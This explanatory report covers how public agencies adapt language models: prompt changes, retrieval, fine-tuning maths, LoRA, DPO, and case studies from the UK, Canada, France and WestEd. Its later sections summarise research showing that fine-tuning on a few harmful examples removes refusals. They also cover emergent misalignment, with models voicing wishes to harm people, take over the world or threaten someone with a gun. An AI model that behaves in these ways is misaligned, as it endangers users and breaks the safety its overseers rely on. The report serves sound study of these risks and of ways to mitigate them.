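The budget prompt covered a single topic. Changing the general instructions is riskier, as Commey (2026) found in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, which tested two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model did three tasks of 30 cases. In the extraction task, it had to pull details such as an invoice amount out of a text and return them in JSON, a format that other software can read. In the RAG task, it had to answer from a supplied text and cite it. The third task tested whether the model followed exact instructions, such as how many sentences to write.

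Commey ran every case under five prompts. The first was a basic prompt for the task. The other four added, in turn, a short reminder to follow instructions, a set of generic rules after the user's question, a full "improved" system prompt, and general guidance worded to avoid conflicting with the task. The table shows how many of the 30 cases passed every check.

| Task and model | Basic | Reminder | Generic rules | Full system prompt | Non-conflicting guidance |
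|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, Llama | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Extraction, Qwen | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| RAG, Llama | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| RAG, Qwen | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Instructions, Llama | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Instructions, Qwen | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

The full system prompt raised Llama's extraction score from 0 to 28, and a team that tested nothing else would have adopted it. On the RAG task, the same prompt cut Qwen's passes from 26 to 16. The generic rules cut them to 9 but slightly raised Llama's score. A prompt that helps one model can therefore harm another, which is a reason to retest the prompt whenever the supplier replaces the model.

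Qwen's fall from 26 to 9 is too large to plausibly be chance, but differences of two or three cases could easily be. The RAG check looked only for a citation marker and certain expected words, so it shows that Qwen stopped giving answers in the required form, but some of those answers may still have been true. Commey wrote the prompts, cases and checks alone, expanded the cases from templates and ran each one only once per prompt. Larger models like the one behind GOV.UK Chat may be less sensitive. The experiment shows that a sensible-looking instruction can do harm, but not how often this happens in a public service.

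The usual protection is a regression test, a fixed set of cases that the team reruns after every change to check that what worked before still works. The set has to cover every task the system performs. GOV.UK Chat's developers similarly expect each change to improve at least one of their six criteria without harming the others, and they abandon changes that don't work.

They also rule out fixes aimed at single questions. Suppose the system tells the parent of a one-year-old in England that they can get 15 free hours. Someone could add the sentence "Working parents of one-year-olds get 30 hours" to the system prompt, and the system would pass that test question. But the model might then give the same figure to a parent in Scotland, and the sentence would stay in the prompt after the rule had changed. The team would also need an enormous number of such sentences to cover hundreds of thousands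 of pages. A general instruction to name the nation and every excluding condition would take longer to get right, but it could also improve answers about student finance and prescriptions.

Canada allows more specific help through departmental prompts and stored golden answers. These can correct a known problem quickly, and each department's experts know which details matter. But someone has to check every prompt and stored answer when the rules change. This may be manageable for ten departments and a budget that everyone knows will be out of date within a year.

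### Why GOV.UK Chat relies on retrieval instead of fine-tuning

In a case study of GOV.UK Chat, DSIT explains that retrieval gives more accurate and relevant answers than fine-tuning because GOV.UK content changes often. When the childcare entitlement rose, updating the page was enough with retrieval. A team that had fine-tuned the old figure into its model would have had to write new examples, then retrain and retest the model, and the old figure might still have appeared in some answers.

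The reasoning is convincing for facts that change, but it is based only on how the two methods work. DSIT's case study contains no test figures comparing them. The case study also doesn't establish whether fine-tuning would help with things that stay the same when a rule changes.

A model could learn tone and format by fine-tuning on approved answers. GOV.UK's writing style changes much more slowly than its benefit rates, so the model wouldn't go out of date every month. But a team should try a prompt first, because it may be enough. In Commey's extraction task, instructions alone took both models from near-total failure to near-perfect output.

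Classification is a stronger candidate. GOV.UK Chat's router has to distinguish greetings, requests for advice and questions that the guidance can answer, and these categories don't depend on this year's childcare rules. A small model trained on a few thousand sorted questions might do this faster than a large general one, which would matter for a system that takes 10.7 seconds to answer. Dub told a reader who thought a general model excessive that the British team already uses smaller models where it can, but he did not say whether the team had trained any of them.

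Fine-tuning is probably most justified where a government wants to run a small model on its own computers, for instance because the documents are confidential. A small model's errors are harder to correct by changing the prompt. No single prompt gave the best result on all three tasks for either of Commey's models. A team that can't switch to a larger model may therefore have to change the weights.

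The Canadian government has taken this route for translation, a task that depends more on vocabulary than on current facts. The Translation Bureau's *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes* describes GCtranslate, a tool for federal employees that uses the government's own terminology in English and French. According to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026), the tool's developers trained it on the Bureau's large collection of professional translations, and employees have used it for more than 300 million words. "Trained" could mean that they fine-tuned an existing model or built a new one. The developers plan to retrain the tool periodically to keep its vocabulary up to date. That schedule suits official terminology, which changes gradually, but would be too slow for an entitlement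 that doubles on a fixed day in September.

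## How does fine-tuning correct an error?

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights so that an approved answer becomes more probable, which leaves less probability for the faulty one. The training may take only a few hours, but collecting good examples and testing the result take much longer.

### From observed failures to training examples

In the invented batch of 100 failures described earlier, the model misread the right passage in 11 cases, nine of them serious. Suppose most of those 11 answers leave out a condition that excludes some people, such as the £100,000 income limit on free childcare. The team has tried better prompts without success. It can't switch to a stronger model because the documents are confidential and its own computers can only run a small model.

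The team first groups the failures by type of fault. Grouping them by subject would put the missing income limit with other childcare failures, most of which have different causes. Experts then write the answer the system should have given in each case. They should use only the passages the model received, because adding a fact from memory trains the model to state things its passages don't support.

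Eleven corrected answers are too few, because a model could learn to reproduce them almost word for word and still drop conditions everywhere else. The team therefore adds varied cases of the same fault, such as questions about student finance or visas, and puts the excluding condition at the top of some passages and near the bottom of others. It also needs cases with no excluding condition, or the model may start inventing exceptions. The team can change the figures in some passages, say from £100,000 to £85,000, so that the model can't answer correctly from what it learned in training.

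A language model can draft many of these variations with little effort. Experts still have to check them, because the tuned model will tend to reproduce any faults in the examples.

Before training, the team sets aside part of the collection as a held-out set. Holding out whole subjects is safer than splitting at random, because a random split may put one version of a question in the training set and another in the held-out set, which can make the results misleading. If the team trains on childcare and student finance and the new model then includes the excluding conditions in answers about visas, the improvement has spread beyond the training examples.

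Finally, the old and new models answer the held-out questions, and experts grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The old model should have the best prompt the team could find. Otherwise the team could credit fine-tuning with an improvement that one more sentence in the system prompt might have produced. The team also reruns its regression test.

### The loss on a three-token answer

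Training needs a number that measures how far the model is from producing the approved answer. This number is the loss. Language models handle text in small pieces called tokens, and the usual loss for fine-tuning on approved answers, known as supervised fine-tuning, is the negative sum of the log probabilities of the answer's tokens:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the input, including the system prompt and any retrieved passages, $y_t$ is token $t$ of the approved answer, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of approved tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the set of model weights. The logarithm is natural.

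Suppose a parent asks how many free childcare hours they get but doesn't say where in the United Kingdom they live. The model has been answering as if everyone lived in England. The experts want it to reply "Which nation?", which we treat as three tokens. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Token | Probability before training | Loss before | Probability after training | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
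| Which | 0.05 | 2.996 | 0.60 | 0.511 |
| nation | 0.40 | 0.916 | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| ? | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| Whole answer | 0.018 | 4.017 | 0.456 | 0.785 |

The probability of the whole answer is the product of the three token probabilities, so it rises from under 2% to about 46%. To raise it, the training program calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss. It then shifts all the weights slightly in those directions and repeats the process with other examples, often going through the full set several times.

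About three-quarters of the original loss comes from the first token. Once a reply has started with "Which", the model predicts the rest fairly easily, so the training mostly changes whether the model asks a question.

The loss doesn't measure how much an error would harm the reader. If the model gives the correct token "30" a probability of 0.5, that adds 0.69 to the loss. The model adds the same amount by giving a probability of 0.5 to "can" in an approved answer where "may" would have worked equally well. A falling loss therefore doesn't prove that serious errors are disappearing, and the team has to grade the model's answers to find out.

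### Low-rank adaptation

Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory, because the computer has to store several extra values for each weight it trains. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this extra storage by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them.

Much of a language model consists of layers that multiply a list of numbers $x$ by a large table of weights, the matrix $W$. With LoRA, the layer computes

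$$h = Wx + BAx$$

where $W$ stays fixed and only $A$ and $B$ change during training. Take a layer whose matrix $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a size found in Mistral 7B, a small model from the French company Mistral AI. At rank 8, $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 8. $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and expands those 8 numbers back to 4,096. The numbers of trained values are:

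$$\text{full fine-tuning: } 4096 \times 4096 = 16{,}777{,}216$$

$$\text{LoRA: } (4096 \times 8) + (8 \times 4096) = 65{,}536$$

LoRA thus trains one value for every 256 in the original matrix, or about 0.4%. Developers usually set $B$ to zero at the start, so $BA$ is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the base model. Many versions also multiply $BA$ by a fixed scaling factor, which doesn't change the number of trained values.

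Training so few values limits what the addition can learn. It can respond to only eight combinations of the layer's inputs, whatever the training examples contain. This is often enough for a general habit, such as asking which nation someone lives in. A team that wants to change more can raise the rank, and at rank 64 the same layer would have 524,288 trained values. The computer still has to run the whole model on every example. A variant called QLoRA reduces the memory this takes by storing the fixed weights at lower precision, typically four bits each.

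Because $A$ and $B$ can be stored separately from $W$, a team can remove them to get the base model back. It can also use the same base model with one pair for summarising and another for sorting questions. Matrices trained for one base model generally don't work with another, so a team that replaces its base model has to train new ones. It should therefore keep the training examples as carefully as the weights.

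LoRA requires access to the weights. A team that buys a closed model can fine-tune it only if the supplier offers this as a service, and then the supplier chooses the method.

### Training on pairs of good and bad answers

Supervised fine-tuning uses only the approved answer. A team that has corrected its system's failures also has the bad answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes use of both. Each training example consists of a question $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The loss is

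$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability given by a fixed copy of the model made before this training. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A higher value of the constant $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour.

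Suppose a parent asks, "Should I cut my hours to stay under the £100,000 limit?" The good answer explains the limit and what counts towards it. The bad answer also gives the limit but tells the parent to cut their hours, advice that a service like GOV.UK Chat shouldn't give. Before training, the log probabilities are −40 for the good answer and −35 for the bad one, so the model gives the bad answer a higher probability. (Values this low are normal, because a whole answer's probability is the product of many token probabilities.) Both ratios in the formula equal 1 at this point, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693.

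After some training, the good answer has risen to −36 and the bad one has fallen to −45. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the calculation is

$$0.1 \times [(-36 + 40) - (-45 + 35)] = 0.1 \times [4 + 10] = 1.4$$

and the loss is $-\log \sigma(1.4)$, or about 0.22.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the good answer had fallen to −42 and the bad one to −51, the difference would still be 14 and the loss still 0.22, although both answers would have become less likely. The model would then produce other answers more often, which could be better or worse than either. This is another reason to read the model's answers as well as watch the loss.

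The team can also easily teach the wrong preference by accident. If the experts' answers are nearly always longer than the rejected ones, the model may simply become wordier. The two answers in a pair should differ as little as possible apart from the fault the team wants to remove.

Preference pairs are useful for faults that are easier to recognise than to describe, such as a patronising tone. Experts can often choose the better of two drafts faster than they can write a new one. Lu and colleagues list training on preference data among the ways a government can adapt an open model for safety. Judging by their published accounts, the public-sector projects described below used the simpler method of training on one target answer for each input.

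### WestEd's 48 examples

The most complete account of fine-tuning written for public agencies comes from WestEd, an American education nonprofit. Its two briefs, *Fine-Tuning Models in a Secure AI Environment* (LeBeau, Clarke and colleagues, 2025), describe how WestEd fine-tuned a model to write reading passages for school English tests. Nobody's benefits depended on the output, and specialists would have edited it before any pupil saw it.

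The team began with a structured prompt that set the grade level, length, reading difficulty, topic and required standards. Experts graded the resulting passages against criteria fixed in advance. They found passages that were too long and too hard for the intended age, with awkward phrasing and some factual errors or exaggerations. The model also didn't always follow the prompt.

WestEd then used RAG to give the model examples of good writing to imitate. LeBeau and colleagues report that this brought no significant improvement. The result has little bearing on a service like GOV.UK Chat, which uses RAG to retrieve the facts for its answers.

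The organisation had 60 suitable passages from its own work. It held out 12 for testing, choosing one at random for each combination of grade level and passage type, and trained on the other 48. Each line of the training file was one example, with the system prompt, a typical request and the desired passage. LeBeau and colleagues say that a model can start to improve with as few as 10 well-made examples and that about 50 typically bring significant gains. That may hold for one kind of document in a fixed format, but a component that sorts questions on every subject from visas to tax would probably need many more examples.

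Preparing the data took about two weeks of staff time, and the training took three to five hours. The training program went through about 62,000 tokens of examples three times, for a total of 186,000 tokens. At the price LeBeau and colleagues quote for OpenAI's GPT-4o, $3.75 per million tokens, this would have cost about 70 cents, and they put the bill at around a dollar. Even at ten times that price, the training would cost far less than two weeks of salaries.

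The tuned model's passages were more suitable in length and reading difficulty. They were closer to the format content developers wanted, with more scope for questions that matched the grade's standards. But the model still had trouble including accurate details from pupils' lives, which had been one of the project's main aims.

WestEd describes these gains as substantial but publishes no scores, so outsiders can't judge their size. The briefs acknowledge that 12 test cases were too few to measure the gains precisely. If 9 of 12 passages had met the criteria, for example, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 43% to 95%. Factual errors were among the original complaints, but the list of improvements doesn't include factual accuracy.

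### Habits and facts

WestEd's results are consistent with how fine-tuning works. All 48 training examples showed a passage of suitable length and difficulty, so every training step pushed the weights in a similar direction. But a particular fact might appear in only one example.

This is why fine-tuning suits format, tone and classification. A team can also teach a model when to refuse, if the examples include both questions it should refuse and questions it should answer. A model trained only on refusals of questions about the £100,000 limit may stop explaining the limit. The training set should pair a refusal of "Should I cut my hours?" with a full answer to "What is the income limit?"

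Fine-tuning is a poor way to correct facts that change, so GOV.UK Chat leaves them to retrieval. Training on the new childcare figure makes the model more likely to answer 30 to similar questions, but its weights may also reflect hundreds of older pages with the figure 15, and it can still give that answer when a parent words the question differently. The team can't inspect the weights for remaining traces of the old rule. When the model answers from its weights, the parent also has no source page to check.

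A model can still learn new knowledge through training. *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (2025), a study by the French telecoms company Orange, adapted Mistral 7B to defence. It combined instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests and answers, with continued pre-training, in which the model practises predicting the next token in ordinary documents from the field. The adapted models had better background knowledge and performed better on defence tasks, and their general abilities held steady or improved. Learning a field this way takes far more text than correcting a habit, and it suits knowledge that stays valid for years.

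Fine-tuning can also improve how a model uses retrieved facts. For this, the training examples contain passages and show the model how to answer from them and cite them. France's government trained one of its first models this way.

### France's Albert models

DINUM, the French government's central digital directorate, has used the name Albert for several things, including a family of fine-tuned models, an assistant for advisers and a technical service that connects ministries to other models. The history of the models is easy to confuse with that of the assistant.

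AgentPublic, the page on which French administrations share their fine-tuned models, lists these as the up-to-date ones:

| Model | Administration | Base model | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guillaume Tell | DINUM | OpenHermes 2.5, a version of Mistral 7B | Answering questions in conversation |
| Albert Light | DINUM | Llama 2 13B | Answering questions in conversation |
| LLaMandement, in two sizes | Tax administration | Llama 2 13B and 7B | Summarising parliamentary amendments |

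Guillaume Tell has the best-documented training data. Featherless AI, which hosts the model, reports in *AgentPublic/guillaumetell-7b* (2024) that the developers used 3,880 synthetic (program-generated) RAG instructions and 5,000 "chatRAG" instructions. The data came from service-public.fr, the French government's information site. The developers trained the model with LoRA and stored its weights at four bits. They wanted it to answer officials' questions from five supplied sources and cite the source for each statement so that the officials could check it.

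Teaching a model to cite sources correctly is a sensible use of fine-tuning, because the skill stays the same when the rules change. But Featherless AI doesn't report the base model's score on the same questions, so we can't tell how much the 8,880 examples improved on what the model could already do.

AgentPublic's *LlaMAndement-13b* describes the tax administration's tool as an experimental AI trained to summarise amendments. This task also has a stable form. Each request includes the content of the amendment, and the model only has to condense it in the style officials expect.

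DINUM's models aged quickly. AgentPublic also hosts a later model, *albert-spp-8b*, built on Meta's Llama 3, but it is missing from the list of maintained models. Etalab's *albert-spp*, the government register entry for the related code, shows that the developers last changed the code in April 2025 and have since archived it.

Advisers tested the assistant in 48 France Services centres, where people get help with administrative procedures. According to Génération-NT's *Albert*, the assistant searched a trusted set of documents and drafted an answer with its sources. Trade unions reported recurring technical faults and wrong answers. In January 2026, World is Small's *Albert, l’IA de l’État français, ne sera pas généralisée après des ratés* reported that DINUM would not extend the tool in its existing form, though it was already working on a new assistant for the centres.

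The two reports don't show that fine-tuning failed, because neither identifies the model behind the assistant or traces the wrong answers to a cause. The documents, the search or the model could have been at fault, and DINUM hasn't published a breakdown that would show which.

DINUM's larger projects now rely on a supplier's models. DINUM's *Albert API* describes the surviving technical service as the directorate's installation of OpenGateLLM, an open-source tool that the French state developed. The service gives public services access to various language models, including Mistral's. A November 2025 agreement set out a partnership to test Mistral's proprietary models in several government products until June 2026 (Ministère de l'Économie, 2025). One of these products, the Assistant, went to 10,000 officials. Journal du Net's *L'Etat va déployer un assistant IA souverain pour un million de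 fonctionnaires* reports that the government then decided to offer it to about a million, at an estimated cost of €700,000.

The DITP, the French directorate for public-service reform, carried out the official evaluation of that trial. DITP (2026) found that 60.5% of testers felt they had become more skilled during the trial, and that 43% of the beginners used the tool for only one kind of task. These findings concern the users and don't show whether the newer models answer administrative questions better than Guillaume Tell did, or whether anyone fine-tuned those models for the Assistant.

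The French government hasn't given up on fine-tuning. In a call to AI suppliers, DINUM listed specialised model training among the services it wanted. But a better base model may make the tuning unnecessary, a risk that Guillaume Tell illustrates and that LeBeau and colleagues also point out. A team that fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model has to compare it with each new general model, and may find after a year that one of them does the job better without tuning.

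### Few public bodies publish a comparison

Public bodies seem to have published very few before-and-after scores for fine-tuned language models in 2025 and 2026. WestEd describes its improvement without giving scores. Canada's government has reported how many words its trained translation tool has processed, which measures use. The Orange study compares adapted models with the original, but it is a company's research and involved no public service.

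Featherless AI also hosts a prototype for the Belgian State Archives, whose developer used QLoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B on messages from a support mailbox so that a chatbot could reply as the archive's staff would. Old correspondence provides existing answers in the right tone, but it also contains outdated instructions and staff mistakes, so someone would have to check the replies one by one before training. The project is known only through a secondhand description, which doesn't indicate whether anyone did this and includes no test scores.

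A team that already has a held-out set could publish a useful comparison with little extra work. It could report the scores of the base model with its best prompt and of the tuned model, with the number of test questions and serious errors for each. Without such figures, a government considering fine-tuning has to rely mostly on laboratory results from tasks that may differ a good deal from its own.

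## What can fine-tuning damage, and how is the damage detected?

Fine-tuning can damage abilities unrelated to the fault it corrects. The training program adjusts weights that the model also uses for other tasks, and the loss measures only the answers in the training set. If an adjustment makes the approved childcare answers more probable but worsens the model's Welsh, the loss still falls. Laboratories have documented four kinds of damage: forgotten skills, new factual errors, weaker refusals and broad misbehaviour.

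### Forgetting

Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities as a model trains on something new. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they were fine-tuned from. Eight specialised in mathematics and eight in programming. The researchers trained the other three themselves, to estimate the nutrients in a meal from an English description.

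Fine-tuning cut the nutrition models' average error by more than half, from 35.3 to 16.4 on the study's measure. But when the researchers described meals in other languages and asked for replies in the same language, the share of replies in the right language fell from 77.3% before training to 1.9% after it. The share of inputs unrelated to food that the models recognised as such also fell, from 98.8% to 22.6%, and one tuned model answered "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value.

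Across the study's 11 measures of general ability, scores fell by an average of 33.2 points. Two nutrition measures fell by more than 75 points each, and the other nine fell by about 24 on average. On one of those nine, which tests answering questions from a supplied passage, as any system that uses RAG must do, the programming models dropped from 86.1% to 62.5%. These models probably trained on far more examples than a public agency would collect, so an agency's losses could be much smaller.

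A general knowledge exam can miss this kind of damage. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) describes a common check, in which a team gives the model the 14,042 multiple-choice questions of the MMLU benchmark before and after training. Software can grade the answers, so the check is easy to run, but it wouldn't reveal that a model had stopped replying in the user's language. According to *CapTrack* (2026), most earlier work on forgetting tested only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in real use, mainly factual knowledge.

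### New facts and old errors

Training a model on new facts can make it wrong about facts it already knew. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), researchers sorted questions by how reliably a model could already answer them, then trained it only on facts it didn't know. When they continued training until the model had learned those facts, it correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions it had known best. When they stopped training early, it correctly answered 95.6% of them.

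Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 facts it always got right and 8,000 it never got right, all written as short questions such as "What is the capital of France?" Its accuracy on a separate set of well-known facts rose to 93% while it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. A version trained only on known facts finished at about 96%, so the unknown facts caused the fall.

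One explanation is that such training teaches a model to answer whether or not it has learned the answer. Kaplan and colleagues found more support for another explanation, that new facts interfere with what the model has already learned about similar items. After they taught the model that "Bergadena", an invented city, is in Greece, it began making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they used strings of random characters as names, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. Training a government model on the rules of a new benefit might therefore do more harm if the benefit's name resembles that of an old one, though these experiments didn't test benefits.

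The questions in both experiments came without source documents. In a RAG training set, the approved answer repeats facts from the supplied passage, so the model can lower its loss by using the passage instead of memorising anything, which probably reduces the danger a good deal. If an expert adds a detail from memory, that detail loses this protection. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reviews studies that found more invention in long answers too, including one that examined unknown facts claim by claim. A single unsupported sentence in an otherwise sound answer may therefore matter.

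### Weaker refusals

Suppliers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning can weaken those refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They wrote 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade the models' replies. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, made it comply with nearly any of the instructions. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless question-and-answer data also weakened refusals, though less.

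Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. One explanation collected in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. If refusals usually start with "I can't" and every approved answer in the fine-tuning data starts by helping, fine-tuning makes the model less likely to start with a refusal, and a reply that starts helpfully tends to continue that way. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that fine-tuning disrupts an internal mechanism that steers harmful requests towards a refusal.

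Some of the best recent evidence comes from two studies that the National Research Council Canada, a government laboratory, ran for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Both tested openly available models, not any department's system. In the first, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion. Each training run used 14,624 harmless question-and-answer pairs from one of two public collections. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests, some of them for unqualified medical, financial or legal advice. Fine-tuning substantially increased compliance with these requests in every combination of model and data.

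Researchers repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the order of the examples. The largest difference was between a model that complied with 73% of the requests and one that complied with 82%. Training the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions did much less damage, which suggests that most of the harm comes from how much the new answers differ from what the model would have written.

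The second study, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), trained four models on tasks with checkable answers and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. The table gives the results for school mathematics, using the most accurate LoRA version of each model.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
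|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 9.7% | 35.8% | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 45.9% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 57.7% | 72.8% | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Qwen, 8 billion | 44.4% | 76.8% | 6.8% | 7.0% |

Three models became slightly less safe by this measure, and the smaller Qwen became much safer. The choice of test could reverse a result, as it did for the larger Llama model, which looked safer than before on one set of unsafe questions and less safe on another. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that the same kind of mathematics data substantially damaged the same Llama model, so the training settings or the grading probably matter a lot too.

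The judge also mislabeled some responses. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice science questions, where the correct output is one letter. Some of the Qwen models then replied to unsafe questions with single letters, and the judge marked many of those letters as unsafe. An agency that fine-tunes a small model to sort questions into categories could easily get a meaningless safety score for the same reason.

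These results suggest that, in current small open models, harmless training data can weaken refusals and nobody can predict by how much without testing. They are weaker evidence about large closed models. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, they saw a very different pattern and suspected that OpenAI was adding safety checks.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including wishes to harm people and take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It differs from a failure to refuse harmful requests because the user hasn't asked for anything harmful.

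Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original rate of 20% came from eight questions chosen for their interesting answers, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each model on a single pass through 5,400 examples of insecure code, and trained a copy on secure code for comparison. The models then completed 240 neutral sentences three times each, and another language model scored how well the completions matched human values.

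GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two of the 12 open models did so in both runs, and each has more than 200 billion weights. Two copies of one of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, completed a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. The copy trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then firing it.

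One possible explanation is that the base model already contains a pattern for writing as a malicious character, as the title of *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises. Flawed code would fit that character, so training on it would strengthen the pattern everywhere. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested. It also describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, which is hard to reconcile with the effect appearing in two models out of 12, although differences in the kind of bad training data may explain part of the gap.

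Misalignment is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the measured rate of misalignment changed substantially when researchers rescored the same outputs with a different judge or threshold. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect depended on the length of the responses. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly push the models into misalignment and back.

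### How much of this applies to a public agency?

An agency with a few thousand reviewed answers has enough data to damage a model by fine-tuning it. Some Qwen models replied in single letters after fine-tuning on the multiple-choice science set, which had only 2,201 training examples. But those examples all had the same very short format, and reviewed answers to citizens would vary much more.

Of the government models described earlier, France's Guillaume Tell is the closest to the one Fraser and colleagues tested for refusals. They used a similar fine-tuning method with somewhat more data, and found a clear loss of refusals. A team planning such a project should expect some loss until its own tests show otherwise.

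Emergent misalignment is less likely, because an agency's reviewed answers resemble the secure code in Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison more than the insecure code, and most agencies would tune models far smaller than 200 billion weights. The risk would increase if a team trained on unchecked old correspondence, since Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments in which medical and legal training data also caused emergent misalignment. These experiments don't show how many mistakes a set of mostly sound letters would have to contain to cause it.

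Both Canadian studies tested only English, a serious gap for a government that has to serve people in two official languages. They also tested the models without retrieved passages, a government's system prompt or guardrails. A guardrail might block a harmful reply from a weakened model, or it might fail because it was tuned to the base model's outputs and the fine-tuned model's are different.

General safety tests barely cover harmless questions that a government model should still decline to answer. GOV.UK Chat, for example, should decline to tell a parent whether to cut their working hours. A fine-tuned model could pass every test about weapons and still start giving personal financial advice.

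### Countermeasures and their measured effect

The simplest precaution is to mix other material into the training set, such as general examples that give the model some practice in its old abilities. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that replaying existing knowledge only partly prevented the damage from new facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a small number of known facts late in training reduced hallucinations, which is encouraging because a team could do this with little effort.

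Refusal examples should help in the same way, but how much is less clear. To measure the damage separately from any remedy, Fraser and colleagues used training sets without safety-related questions, so their results don't show how much refusal examples help.

Training for fewer steps works well against emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not measurably worse than its secure-code counterpart. In five of seven affected runs, that copy had learned at least 90% of the coding task. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%. They couldn't save copies of GPT-4o during training, so they cut its learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, to 3% of the usual value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

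"Not measurably worse" is a lenient standard, because a small effect can go unnoticed. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also tested different learning schedules and found no good run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. Stopping training early could also make refusals worse. In the 2026 Canadian study, harmful replies generally increased during the first two passes through the data and then declined, while accuracy was usually highest at the end. The team in the 2025 study saw no such recovery. A developer should therefore save copies of the model at several points in training and test them all.

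A penalty for departing from an earlier version of the model has the clearest measured benefit against factual errors. In simplified form, the loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{v} p_{\text{ref}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss, $p_{\text{ref}}(v)$ is the probability that a fixed earlier copy of the model gives to token $v$ at a given position in a training answer, $p_\theta(v)$ is the probability from the model in training, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the earlier copy gives "may" 0.9 and "can" 0.1, and the model in training has drifted to 0.5 for each. The sum is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the model hadn't drifted, the sum would be zero.

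Kaplan and colleagues saved their fixed copy of the model after one pass through the known facts, when it had learned the format but nothing new. With the penalty, accuracy on the held-out facts fell about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 points without it, and the model learned almost as many new facts. LoRA alone gave little protection. At every rank they tried, accuracy ended between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% with the penalty.

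In another experiment, only the attention layers, the parts of the model that relate tokens to one another, were trained. The model learned the question format and kept 93% accuracy on the held-out facts, but learned only 1% of the new ones. That would be an advantage for an agency that wants to teach the model a habit and supply the facts through retrieval.

Tang and colleagues leave the damaged model as it is and give its answer to the original model, which writes the final reply. The share of replies in the user's language recovered from 1.9% to 73.7%, while the nutrition error rose only from 16.4 to 18.4. Running two models one after the other takes longer, which would be hard to accept in a chatbot that already needs ten seconds per answer.

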